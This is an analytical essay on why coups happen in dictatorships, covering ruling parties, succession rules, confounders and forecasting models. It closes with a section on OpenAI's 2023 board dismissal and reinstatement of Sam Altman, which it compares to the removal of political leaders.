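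Even a yearly score does not show which institutions a ruler controls, and this can affect a plotter's decision. Two rulers may both score 0.5, one because he has replaced the army's commanders and the other because he controls his party and its appointments. Suppose the colonel fears a purge equally under each, and so will attempt a coup only if his chance of success is at least 42 per cent. If the new commanders have reduced his chance to 35 per cent under the first ruler, he will stay loyal. Under the second, the old commanders still have their troops and his chance is 53 per cent, so he will attempt a coup.

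## Ruling parties, legislatures and the coups they prevent

Party regimes face fewer than half as many coup attempts per country-year as personalist dictatorships, and political scientists often credit the ruling party. They argue that a party, and perhaps a legislature, gives the ruler's colleagues ways to protect themselves without a coup. If so, these institutions should prevent coups by members of the ruling coalition more than coups by outsiders, who cannot use them.

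### The power-sharing argument

A dictator needs allies and can promise them a share of office and income in return for loyalty, but no court will enforce the promise. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that secrecy makes the problem worse, because allies who cannot see whether the ruler is keeping his word may rebel over a false rumour or discover a real betrayal too late to resist it.

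Regular meetings make a breach easier to notice. Members of a council that meets every week learn about budgets and appointments, and they know at once if the ruler stops consulting them. In Algeria in 1967, Boumédiène no longer convened the council he shared with his colleagues, so they could tell that he was excluding them.

Knowing that the ruler has broken a promise helps his allies only if they can respond together. A party brings them into regular contact and gives them procedures for acting as a group. In Boix and Svolik's account, the ruler keeps his promises because his allies could rebel if he broke them. If he becomes so strong that a rebellion would be hopeless, the institutions stop working or break down.

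Allies also need a reason to wait for future rewards. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) uses a simple game to show why payments alone will not keep a strong rival loyal. Controlling the executive is worth *O*. A rival can seize a fraction *f* of that value by building a subversive organization at cost *c*. He can also rebel at a further cost *r*, with a chance *v* of taking power. The ruler may pay him *t*.

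Once he has an organization, the rival gets *fO* − *c* + *t* if he holds back and *vO* − *c* − *r* + *t* if he rebels. He therefore rebels if:

*vO* − *r* > *fO*

The rival keeps the payment either way, so it cancels out. If he builds no organization, he cannot rebel, so the ruler has no reason to pay him and loyalty earns him nothing. Suppose *O* is 100, *f* is 0.1, *v* is 0.4, *c* is 10 and *r* is 20. Rebellion is then worth 10, while loyalty and building an organization without rebelling are both worth 0.

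A party can make loyalty pay by offering a career. Suppose a loyal member has a chance *n* each year of holding a lesser office worth *o*, its value grows at a rate *π* as he is promoted, and he values next year's income at *δ* times this year's. If *n* stays constant, which simplifies Magaloni's version, the career is worth:

*nδo*/(1 − *δ*(1 + *π*))

With *o* at 4, *δ* at 0.9, *π* at 0.02 and *n* at 50 per cent, loyalty is worth about 22 to the rival and rebellion 10. If *n* falls below about 23 per cent, he does better by rebelling. He will therefore stay loyal only if he can count on his chance of office, which he cannot do if the ruler decides every appointment. Magaloni concludes that the ruler has to hand control of appointments to a party that people expect to last. The ruler can still purge rivals, but frequent purges make everyone else doubt their prospects.

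Party rules can offer a way to remove the leader without force. In June 1957 most members of the Presidium, the Soviet party's top committee, turned against Nikita Khrushchev. He insisted that only the larger Central Committee could dismiss him, and it supported him. When the Presidium tried again in October 1964, the Central Committee agreed, and Khrushchev retired on a pension. Military support still mattered in 1957, when the defence minister used military aircraft to fly Central Committee members to Moscow.

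Geddes has a simpler explanation for the stability of party regimes. According to Magaloni's summary, Geddes argues that every faction in a ruling party does better if the party stays united than if it splits. Magaloni objects that this does not explain how the ruler prevents powerful rivals from emerging, or why some single-party regimes have palace coups.

### Mexico and China

The Mexican party that became the PRI began as a deal among armed rivals. Former president Álvaro Obregón had won a second term after his supporters relaxed the constitutional ban on re-election, but an assassin killed him in July 1928 before he took office. Plutarco Elías Calles, who was president when Obregón died, founded the party the following year. Magaloni argues that the other revolutionary warlords accepted the deal only because Calles ruled out his own re-election.

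The fixed term gave ambitious politicians a reason to wait for their turn. It also made the presidency less valuable. If a politician values each year in office at 90 per cent of the year before, six years are worth 47 per cent as much as holding office forever. Regular elections, even uncompetitive ones, obliged the leadership to hand out new posts on schedule.

The deal did not fully bind Calles at first. He dominated the next three presidents from behind the scenes, until Lázaro Cárdenas, who had built up his own support in the army and the unions, sent him into exile in 1936. Cárdenas left office when his term ended in 1940.

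Because Mexico allowed opposition parties, insiders could also leave the PRI and challenge it at the polls, as Cárdenas's son Cuauhtémoc did in 1988. Magaloni argues that this option gives a ruling party's members more leverage over the leader. In a single-party regime, members can challenge the leader only by force.

After Mao Zedong died in 1976, China's leaders tried to prevent another personal dictatorship. Under Deng Xiaoping, the 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. The Communist Party held congresses every five years and developed informal rules on retirement. Its leadership passed from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao in 2002 and from Hu to Xi Jinping in 2012, both times without violence.

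These rules constrained Deng's successors more than Deng himself. He never held the presidency or the top party post, yet he and other party elders forced out two party leaders, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989.

Xi then removed much of what still constrained his power. In 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit, which had never covered the party leadership or command of the armed forces, the posts that carry most of the power. In 2022 Xi took a third term as party leader and filled the party's top committee with allies. In October 2025 the party expelled General He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces.

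China fits Boix and Svolik's warning that institutions depend on a balance of power within the ruling coalition. The rules on succession lasted only two full handovers, and Xi could discard them once his colleagues were too weak to stop him. China still has a ruling party, a legislature and regular congresses, so a dataset that records only whether these exist would show no change. Xi has faced no publicly known coup attempt, which is compatible with the view that a ruler can be fairly safe once he has taken power from his colleagues.

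### Reshuffling coups and regime-change coups

Statistical tests give mixed support to the power-sharing argument. Jun Koga Sudduth and Nam Kyu Kim examined it in a 2021 study, using logit models and data on 118 countries from 1946 to 2010. Of the 310 coup attempts in the study, 193 aimed at regime change and 117 at reshuffling.

In *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow*, Kim and Sudduth find that ruling parties and legislatures each significantly reduce reshuffling coups but do not reduce regime-change coups. The confidence intervals for the effects on regime-change coups include zero and lie entirely within the range that Kim and Sudduth treat as negligible, which is evidence against a large effect rather than merely a failure to detect one.

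A ruling party lets members of the ruling coalition monitor, bargain with or replace a leader who they worry is cheating them or governing badly. It cannot satisfy the plotters of a regime-change coup, who want to replace the system itself. Gaddafi's group wanted to abolish Libya's monarchy, but no royal council would have voted for that, and junior officers would have had no seats on one.

A ruling party might still deter outsiders by mobilizing the public against a coup. Sudduth argues that this effect exists but is offset by resentment among people excluded from the institutions. The two effects would have to be similar in size to cancel out, and it is also possible that neither matters much.

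Sudduth concludes that institutions help against less than 38 per cent of coup attempts, the share that aimed at reshuffling. This may understate their importance because coups that institutions prevented do not appear in the data. For illustration, if a ruling party halved the rate of reshuffling attempts and did not affect the others, reshuffling coups would make up 49 per cent of attempts in regimes without a party, given that ruling parties existed in about 73 per cent of the country-years. Adding a party would then reduce total attempts by about a quarter, so the much lower coup rate of party regimes would probably have other causes as well.

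If coders tend to assume that failed plotters against a ruling party wanted to overthrow the whole regime, they will also exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of coup.

Bove and Rivera (2015) report a result more favourable to legislatures in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*. Across all authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2004, elected legislatures were associated with a lower risk of coups, and purges of insiders with a higher risk. They suggest that powerful people can use a legislature to defend their property or oppose a policy, and that reformers inside the coalition can use it to pursue gradual change. Both explanations concern people who already have access, so they are compatible with Kim and Sudduth's finding, although Bove and Rivera do not distinguish between types of coup.

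Magaloni doubts that legislative seats confer much power by themselves. A dictator can ignore a member's demands or have the party expel him. On this view, a legislature is useful mainly to people who could threaten the ruler in other ways, for instance by organizing a riot or a rebellion.

### Succession rules

Frantz and Stein (2017) argue in *Countering Coups* that succession rules protect a dictator from coup attempts, even though they regulate his own replacement. Some ambitious insiders have more to gain by waiting, and their reluctance to join a coup makes it harder for plotters to organize one.

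The colonel from the earlier examples illustrates both effects. He needed a 60 per cent chance of success to join a coup when his position was secure. If waiting for a lawful succession is worth 25 to him, and he would forfeit this by joining, he needs a chance of (150 + 25)/(100 + 150), or 70 per cent. Other plotters may never expect to succeed the ruler, but their coup is less likely to work if the colonel refuses to join.

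However, a chosen successor gains allies and resources that he could use to take power early. A ruler may therefore name one only when he already feels safe, in which case regimes with succession rules would have fewer coups, but not because of the rules. A ruler can also provoke a coup by blocking an expected successor. In Zimbabwe in November 2017, President Robert Mugabe dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, apparently to clear the way for Mugabe's wife. The army seized control of the capital about a week later. Mugabe resigned, Mnangagwa replaced him, and the ruling party stayed in power.

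*Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011) suggests that insiders value a settled succession even when they have no chance of becoming leader. Among 258 autocrats since the Second World War who were not monarchs, those who had risen through a party were mostly succeeded by someone from that party. Where no party had chosen a ruler before, insiders accepted a son as heir, which spared them a fight over the leadership. Magaloni similarly argues that in monarchies, which have a low coup rate, members of the royal family can expect to benefit if the existing system survives.

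### Rules that bind and rules on paper

Most dictatorships have both a ruling party and a legislature, so we can learn little about a dictatorship from the mere existence of either. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Meng reports that autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 per cent of the time and a legislature 85 per cent from 1946 to 2008. Yet 44 per cent of leadership transitions in autocracies were not peaceful. Meng argues that an institution can constrain a ruler only if it shifts power to other members of the elite.

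Senior posts can do this because a vice-president or defence minister who stays in office for years acquires resources and followers. He becomes an obvious person for others to rally around if the president breaks his promises. An institution therefore meets Meng's test only if it creates a real threat to the ruler.

She illustrates the difference with Guinea and Tanzania, which both had a single ruling party, a legislature and regular elections after independence. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré used the party to spread his own ideas. The constitution set no term limits and no clear order of succession. He left the post of defence minister vacant for long periods, and its holders served less than three years on average. After he died in 1984, the army took power before his colleagues could settle the succession, then dissolved the party and the legislature.

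Tanzania's founding president, Julius Nyerere, adopted term limits and a clear succession procedure, and he kept a working cabinet whose vice-presidents rarely changed. He retired in 1985, and the same party still governs. When President John Magufuli died in March 2021, Vice-President Samia Suluhu Hassan took office within two days, as the constitution required.

The constitution may not be the only reason Tanzania has avoided a successful coup. Soldiers mutinied in January 1964, and Nyerere then disbanded the army and built a new one with recruits from the party's youth wing. Officers loyal to the party may have protected the succession rules, and the rules may have given those officers less reason to intervene.

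The same institution can take either form.

| Institution | On paper | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling party | The ruler chooses its leaders and could dissolve it | It controls appointments, and members expect it to outlast him |
| Legislature | Members owe their seats to the ruler and approve his decrees | Members have supporters or resources of their own |
| Succession rule | The successor's post is vacant or changes hands often | One insider holds the post for years |
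| Term limit | The ruler can get it repealed | Colleagues who want the office can block a repeal |

Binding parties seem to be uncommon. Meng (2019), in *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes*, found that most ruling parties did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader, including many in countries classed as single-party regimes. *All Power to the Party* likewise reports that ruling parties vary considerably in how far they control decisions and resources. Some regimes classed as party regimes in the coup statistics may therefore resemble personalist dictatorships.

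Whether a party outlives its founder is a useful test, but researchers can apply it only after he has gone. While he is in power, they can observe how long ministers stay in their posts, or whether a rule names a successor. Meng (2016), in *The Organizational Weapon*, used indicators of this kind for 37 African countries from 1960 to 2005 and found no evidence that regimes lasted longer when their parties had stronger rules. This weakens the broader claim that such rules help regimes survive, although a regime's lifespan is a poor measure of its coup risk.

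### Parties born in revolutions

Some ruling parties gain protection from coups by creating their own armies. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues study all authoritarian regimes from 1900 to 2015 and argue that those founded in violent social revolutions are especially durable. The revolutionary regimes in Russia, China, Cuba and Vietnam all lasted more than half a century.

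In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Levitsky and Way attribute this to the wars that often follow a revolution. A long struggle against counter-revolutionaries unites the new elite and produces a powerful, loyal security force. It also weakens or destroys rival centres of power, including the old army, the monarchy and the landowners. Once the old officer corps is gone, few people outside the ruling coalition command troops. A revolution could therefore reduce regime-change coups, which ordinary parties and legislatures do not seem to prevent.

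People are more likely to remember the revolutionary regimes that survived. Wars can also destroy such regimes, as in Afghanistan and Cambodia, so looking only at survivors would exaggerate the benefit of fighting. Lachapelle and colleagues reduce this problem by including every authoritarian regime. But durability also depends on surviving uprisings and invasions, so their finding is only indirect evidence about coups.

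Meng's dissertation offers more direct evidence from 34 African countries. She compared parties that had fought for independence with parties that had won it peacefully. The parties that had fought did not have stronger internal rules on most measures, but they were more likely to have independent military structures and seemed much less susceptible to coups. Meng argues that a war of liberation gives its leaders so much authority that they have little need to constrain themselves. These regimes therefore seem to be protected more by their control of the army than by constraints on the leader. They can still face coups, as in Zimbabwe in 2017, when army commanders removed Mugabe even though his party had fought a war of liberation.

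### Whether security comes before the party

Rulers who are already secure may be the ones who build parties, in which case a party would be a sign of security rather than its cause. Magaloni's theory does not rule this out, because she explains what parties do for a dictator but not how credible ones arise.

Meng's evidence suggests that weak leaders, rather than strong ones, adopt rules that bind them. In her model, strong leaders can buy support, so only leaders who face a serious risk of removal have reason to limit their own power. She tested this by using a leader's route to power as a rough measure of strength. Leaders of independence movements and founders of parties, whom she classed as strong, were significantly less likely than others to have a stable vice-president or prime minister, and less likely to adopt succession rules.

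If weak leaders are more likely to adopt binding rules, a simple comparison of regimes with and without them will understate how well the rules prevent coups. Suppose strong leaders face two coup attempts per 100 country-years and weak leaders face eight, and that binding rules halve the weak leaders' rate to four. If all the weak leaders and none of the strong ones adopt the rules, regimes with rules will still have twice the rate of coup attempts of regimes without them.

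The objection that parties merely reflect a ruler's general security remains plausible for parties that do not constrain anyone. A ruler like Sékou Touré can use a party to spread his message without giving up power, and he may be safe for other reasons. Kim and Sudduth's results count against a simple version of this objection. If it were right, regimes with parties should have had fewer coups of both kinds, but only reshuffling coups were less common.

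That pattern could arise even if the party had no effect, provided the members of the ruling coalition already trusted one another. They would have little reason to overthrow their leader and would find it easy to build a party together, but their unity might not discourage excluded officers from plotting against them all.

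## Whether regime type causes coups or accompanies them

A ruling party may be a sign that a regime is secure rather than the reason it is secure, and the same doubt applies to every regime type. Regime type is a predictor if it helps to forecast coups, and a cause if changing it alone would change the number of coups. An insurer pricing political risk needs only a predictor, but replacing personal rule with party rule will prevent coups only if regime type is a cause.

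Regime type can predict coups without causing them if a third factor, called a confounder, affects both. Suppose poor countries have eight coup attempts per 100 country-years and rich countries have one, whatever their regime type. If 80 per cent of personalist country-years and 40 per cent of party country-years are in poor countries, personalist regimes will have 6.6 attempts per 100 country-years and party regimes 3.8, even though regime type has no effect.

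Researchers deal with confounders by comparing regimes that are alike in other respects, usually with a regression. But if a regime provokes coups partly by ruining the economy, for example, comparing it only with equally poor countries leaves out that part of its effect.

### Poverty

*Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, found that countries in the poorest fifth were more than five times as likely to have had a coup as those in the richest fifth.

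The main differences between regimes remain after controlling for income. Djuve and colleagues held income constant and still found that regime-ending coups peaked among mixed regimes. In Zhu's first model, which included income and growth, military and personalist regimes both still had a higher risk than party regimes.

Gassebner and colleagues catalogued the results of 42 earlier statistical studies of coups. Fourteen of these studies include a measure of military rule, and all 14 also control for income. Thirteen of the 14 estimates are positive, meaning more coups under military rule, and nine are statistically significant at the 10 per cent level or better. The studies cover many of the same coups, so they are not independent tests, but poverty alone is unlikely to explain the result.

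There is much less evidence on personalist rule. Only two of the 42 studies, Bove and Rivera's and Marcum and Brown's, have a separate personalist category, and neither found a significant effect. Marcum and Brown did find fewer coups under single-party regimes.

Coups can also make countries poorer. *Political Fragility* (Tucker and Aya 2026), a later IMF paper with the same main title, compares countries that had coups with other countries weighted to resemble them. It estimates that a coup can reduce economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by a total of about five points over the next five years. Sanctions were an important reason in many cases. Some countries may therefore be poor partly because of their coups, and a study that holds income constant could understate the effect of a regime that provoked them.

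### The Cold War

Coups were much more common in some decades than in others. Cebotari and colleagues report an average of 12 a year in the 1960s and three a year from 2010 to 2019, followed by 15 in total from 2020 to 2023. Military regimes were also more common during the Cold War, so part of their high coup rate may reflect the period.

Coup rates would have to differ enormously between the Cold War and the years after it to explain the whole gap between military and party regimes. Suppose every regime had eight coup attempts per 100 country-years during the Cold War and two afterwards. If 90 per cent of military country-years and half of party country-years fell in the Cold War, the rate would be 7.4 for military regimes and 5.0 for party regimes. The military rate would be about one and a half times the party rate, but in Zhu's counts it is more than five times as high.

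Studies that account for the time period differ on whether coups are more common under military rule. Two by Hiroi and Omori, both in the catalogue, control for the Cold War. The first found more coups under military leaders, but the second found no significant difference. Two other studies, one by Johnson and Thyne and one by Kim, compared each country with itself over time and accounted for differences between years. Johnson and Thyne still found more coups under military regimes, but Kim found no clear effect.

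The result for mixed regimes seems more secure. In their first study, which covers 152 countries from 1962 to 2007, Hiroi and Omori found fewer coups in both full democracies and full autocracies than in the regimes between them. Djuve and colleagues also allowed for differences between years, and their index avoids the worst faults of the Polity scale.

### Earlier coups

Countries that have had one coup tend to have more, a pattern political scientists call the coup trap. In the average model that Gassebner and colleagues ran, a previous coup raises the chance of another in a given month by 1.3 percentage points, before accounting for how long ago it happened. The average monthly chance of a coup worldwide is about a third of one percent.

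Controlling for coup history weakens the estimates for regime type more than controlling for poverty does. When Zhu controlled for the time since the last coup, only the estimate for military regimes remained significant.

Coups may repeat because a successful one encourages others by showing that a coup can be organized, or because a divided army produces one after another under any ruler. To distinguish these explanations, Gassebner and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything permanent about it. The effect of ever having had a coup then disappeared, as one would expect if lasting features of a country cause its coups. However, this test is weak because a country can have its first coup only once. The time since the last coup still mattered, which suggests that a recent coup has some effect of its own.

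Officers in a junta often use coups to replace their leader, so a run of recent coups may be part of how a military regime works. If so, controlling for coup history removes some of the effect of military rule. For personalist rulers, causation may also run from coups to regime type, since failed coups tend to make rulers more personalist.

### How the ruler came to power

Many military and personalist rulers took power in coups, so their coup risk may reflect how they gained power rather than how they govern. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, examined this with data on 773 leaders who took control of non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016. About a quarter did so by coup, 108 in regime-change coups and 95 in reshuffling coups.

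Sudduth and Bell argue that a regime-change coup protects the new ruler because defeating an entire government shows other officers how strong his supporters are. A reshuffling coup shows only that he could beat his own colleagues, and it reveals to everyone else that the ruling coalition is divided. An ordinary succession does not reveal such a division, but it shows little about how much support the new ruler has outside the inner circle.

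The table gives the odds of removal by each kind of coup, calculated from the models' coefficients. The models also control for income, growth, war, army size, and the leader's age and time in office.

| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds of removal in a regime-change coup | Odds of removal in a reshuffling coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered in a regime-change coup | Entered without a coup | 0.17 | 1.10 (not significant) |
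| Entered in a reshuffling coup | Entered without a coup | 1.20 (not significant) | 2.21 |
| Military dictatorship | Civilian dictatorship | 0.90 (not significant) | 1.96 (weakly significant) |
| Monarchy | Civilian dictatorship | 0.09 | 0.81 (not significant) |
| Has a ruling party | No ruling party | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Rulers who took power in regime-change coups had about a sixth of the usual odds of being ousted in another, while those who took power in reshuffling coups had more than twice the usual odds of being ousted in another reshuffling coup. Sudduth and Bell conclude that the coup trap consists of successive reshuffling coups, as in Argentina in 1970 and 1971.

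Sudduth and Bell looked at removals by outsiders of all kinds, including rebels and protesters, and found that the protection gained by overthrowing a whole regime faded after about eight or nine years. By then a ruler's allies may be quite different from those who brought him to power.

Sudduth and Bell control for how rulers took power in all their models. They find that military rulers are no more likely than civilian dictators to fall in a regime-change coup. Military rulers have about twice the odds of falling in a reshuffling coup, though the evidence for this is weak. The comparison probably understates the risk in juntas, because it uses the broad definition of military rule, which includes strongmen. Sudduth and Bell don't report models without the control, so their results don't show how much it changes the estimates for military rule. They also have no personalist category, so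 they cannot show whether taking power by coup explains the risk under personalist rule.

The low odds for rulers with a party are hard to reconcile with Kim and Sudduth's finding that parties reduce reshuffling coups but not regime-change coups. Parties might help to defeat coups that they do not deter, which could explain the difference because Kim and Sudduth studied attempts and Sudduth and Bell studied leaders who fell. But in Zhu's counts, attempts against party regimes succeed about as often as any others. Only 66 leaders fell in regime-change coups, so the exact figure of 0.06 deserves little weight.

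Coups can also distort the record of what kind of government they targeted. Cebotari and colleagues report that close to 92 per cent of coups took place under closed or electoral autocracies, whereas by Zhu's counts a quarter of attempts were in democracies. Part of the gap reflects different standards for a democracy, but year-end ratings may also contribute, since they can describe the government after a coup rather than the one it targeted, as the case of Fiji in 1987 suggests.

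### Three million regressions

Whether a factor seems to matter can depend on which other factors a researcher includes. The 42 studies differ widely in which ones they include, and even income, the most common, appears in only 33. Extreme bounds analysis tests a factor in a very large number of combinations with other factors.

Gassebner and colleagues built each of their models in this form:

chance of a coup attempt = *a* + *bM* + *cF* + *dZ* + *e*

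*M* is a set of seven measures: income, growth, democracy, whether the country has had a coup, and three terms for the time since the last coup. Every model includes them because at least 12 earlier studies had used them. *F* is the factor under test, *Z* is a set of up to three other factors, and *e* is the error term. The models also control for the decade, the calendar month and either the region or the country.

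To test purges, for example, they put purges in *F* and ran the model with every possible set of up to three of the other 58 factors, which took about 32,500 regressions. They repeated this for all 59 additional factors, and tested the original seven in a similar way. That came to nearly two million regressions that allowed for region, plus another million that compared each country with itself.

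In the original form of the method, a factor fails if even one of the thousands of models allows for an effect in the opposite direction. Almost no factor passes this test, so Gassebner and colleagues used the looser 90 per cent threshold to decide which factors were robust. The table shows some results from the regional version.

| Factor | Direction of its link with coups | Share of distribution on one side of zero | Share of models in which it was significant |
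|---|---|---|---|
| Previous coup | More | 99.7% | 99% |
| Government crises | More | 99.1% | 98% |
| Higher economic growth | Fewer | 95.6% | 79% |
| Purges | More | 93.5% | 76% |
| Repression | More | 93.3% | 82% |
| General strikes | More | 93.1% | 64% |
| Military officer as chief executive | More | 86.3% | 63% |
| Higher income | Fewer | 70.4% | 22% |
| Democracy | More | 61.6% | 1% |
| Number of separate armed forces | Unclear | 50.6% | 1% |

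Later writers usually cite Gassebner and colleagues for their findings on slow growth, earlier coups and other political violence. Only eight of the 59 additional factors were robust, including secure property rights and democratic neighbours, which were both associated with fewer coups. Civil war also became robust when they compared each country with itself over time.

Democracy fell well short of the threshold, but having a military officer as chief executive came close. On average, having an officer in that role added about 0.17 percentage points to the monthly risk of a coup, or roughly two points a year. That is about half the world's average coup rate, so missing the threshold does not mean the estimated effect was small.

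The analysis cannot settle whether regime type matters, because it did not test personalist, party or mixed regimes. The method may also understate the effects of the regime variables it did test, because every model includes coup history and many include purges or government crises. If military rulers provoke coups by purging their colleagues, a model that holds purges constant will miss part of the effect of military rule. Gassebner and colleagues warn that the test can miss factors that matter and pass factors that do not cause coups.

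### Forecasting models

A forecaster can use regime type to predict coups without knowing whether it causes them. Cebotari and colleagues looked for predictors among a wide range of economic and political measures for more than 190 countries over more than 50 years. They first studied the ten-year window around each coup to find conditions that changed beforehand. They then used machine learning models made of decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, such as whether growth was below a certain level. In these models, one condition can matter more when another is present.

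Some researchers distinguish between fast-moving "stressors", such as low growth, high inflation and conflict, and lasting weaknesses that make a country vulnerable to them. The weaknesses include poverty, inequality, a young population, poor governance, weak democratization and a history of coups. A recession raises the risk of a coup much more in countries with these weaknesses. If regime type works in the same way, its effect could be small in calm years and large in a crisis, and an average across all years would overstate the effect in calm years and understate it in a crisis.

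Cebotari and colleagues say that neither method identifies causes. The model assigned a high probability to most of the coups of 2020–23, which were not used to build it. That is a fair test of whether it misses coups, but its value as a warning also depends on how many countries with high probabilities had no coup. A follow-up, *State Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2025), identifies fragility by how a country's economy or politics responds to shocks, and treats the underlying drivers separately. This helps to avoid the circularity in some definitions of a consolidated democracy.

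In the LSE forecasting model, which covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, military influence in government was more than six times as important as the next predictor. A coup in the previous five years was associated with an increase of about ten percentage points in predicted risk, while growth, inflation and poverty were fairly weak predictors on their own.

This is a student project and deserves less weight than the peer-reviewed studies. Its main result agrees with the high coup rate of military regimes, but "importance" here means how much a measure helps the model predict coups, not how many coups it causes. Military influence is also closely tied to coups themselves, because officers who have recently taken power in one will have high influence in government.

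The model's scores are also hard to interpret as probabilities. The students describe Haiti's score of about 0.3 in 2024 as relatively low, but a true 30 per cent chance in one year would be about seven times the world average. They also note that the score was unusually high for Haiti and that a coup followed within weeks. Armed gangs did most to force out Haiti's prime minister that year, so Powell and Thyne's definition would probably exclude the event. The project uses the Cline Center's broader list, which includes the attack on the United States Capitol in January 2021, an event the model missed entirely.

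### From a coup rate to a warning

Even an accurate coup rate is a poor guide to whether a coup attempt will happen in a particular year. Suppose a type of regime has a 7 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year, which is close to the personalist rate. An analyst who predicts an attempt every year in every such regime will be wrong 93 per cent of the time. An analyst who predicts attempts only in personalist dictatorships will also miss most of them, because 77 per cent of the attempts in Zhu's counts took place under other kinds of government.

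A forecasting model can improve on the regime label, but the rarity of coups limits how much. Of 1,000 country-years under this type of regime, 70 will have an attempt and 930 will not. If a model correctly flags 80 per cent of the years with an attempt and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, it will give 56 correct warnings and 93 false ones. More than six in ten of its warnings will be wrong, although it performs well by both measures. An analyst who never warned of a coup would miss every attempt and still be right in 93 per cent of years.

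Lowering the threshold for a warning would catch more coups but also produce more false alarms. The LSE students note that the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. An embassy that only has to update its evacuation plan can accept many more false alarms than a company that would have to close a mine.

The label is more informative over longer periods. If the annual risk stays at 7 per cent and years are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. In practice coups cluster, so some regimes will have several attempts in a decade and fewer than 52 per cent will have any.

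## What a coup would mean at an AI company

Journalists and researchers also use the word "coup" for two different events involving companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). In the first, insiders remove the head of the company, as the directors of many firms have done. In the second, the head of an AI company, perhaps with a few others, uses its systems to seize control of a state. Nobody is known to have done the second, so the evidence consists of arguments and comparisons with seizures of power that relied on people.

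### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in November 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the business. Three of its six directors also ran the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent.

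Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, removing Altman did not seem feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with him. Like the colonel in the earlier examples, Sutskever had a motive well before he had a good chance of success. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

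The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned, and Microsoft, the largest investor, moved to hire Altman, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had wanted a fuller explanation from the board and had feared that staff would leave en masse.

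In a letter reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, staff said they might leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them of jobs, unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

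Sutskever signed too. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He later testified that he changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman but wanted him to stay because she feared OpenAI would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

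On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two outsiders, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, joined him. OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

Much of the later testimony comes from a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The witnesses had their own interests. Sutskever still owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, and Murati had founded another AI company. But the witnesses disagree more about Altman's conduct than about the sequence of events.

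### Why it was not a coup

The dismissal meets part of Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, because insiders removed the chief executive and acted openly once they had the votes. But OpenAI is not a state, and the directors had the legal authority to dismiss him.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm also found that the old board had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The finding on the board's authority is credible because the directors who commissioned the review had little to gain from defending their predecessors.

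OpenAI's directors also had no force behind them. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup does not require violence, but soldiers who seize a palace can usually stop others from reversing the result. The directors could dismiss Altman but could not stop the staff from following him. Even if the dismissal had been illegal, it would count as a failed attempt under Powell and Thyne's rule, because it lasted four days and a successful coup must last at least seven.

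A closer political parallel to the events at OpenAI is Moscow in June 1957, when most of the Presidium turned against Khrushchev and he appealed to the larger Central Committee. Unlike the committee's members, OpenAI's employees had no vote, so they threatened to leave. Their threat was lawful, as Khrushchev's appeal was, so the staff revolt was not a coup against the board.

### What Altman gained

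Dictators tend to become more personalist after surviving a coup attempt, partly because the attempt exposes their opponents. Something similar happened at OpenAI. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board within days, and Sutskever left the company in May 2024. Altman regained his seat on the board in March 2024. After the staff revolt, future directors also know that nearly all the employees might leave if they dismiss him, which would discourage another attempt even if the rules had not changed.

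The formal changes are partly evidence against this. Executives held three of the six board seats before Altman's dismissal, but when he rejoined the board he was the only executive among seven directors. The board also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. A dictator who survives a coup attempt typically puts loyalists in command of the troops, whereas Altman returned to a board with more outsiders. In practice he may still have become harder to remove, but a single case cannot show whether chief executives generally gain power in this way.

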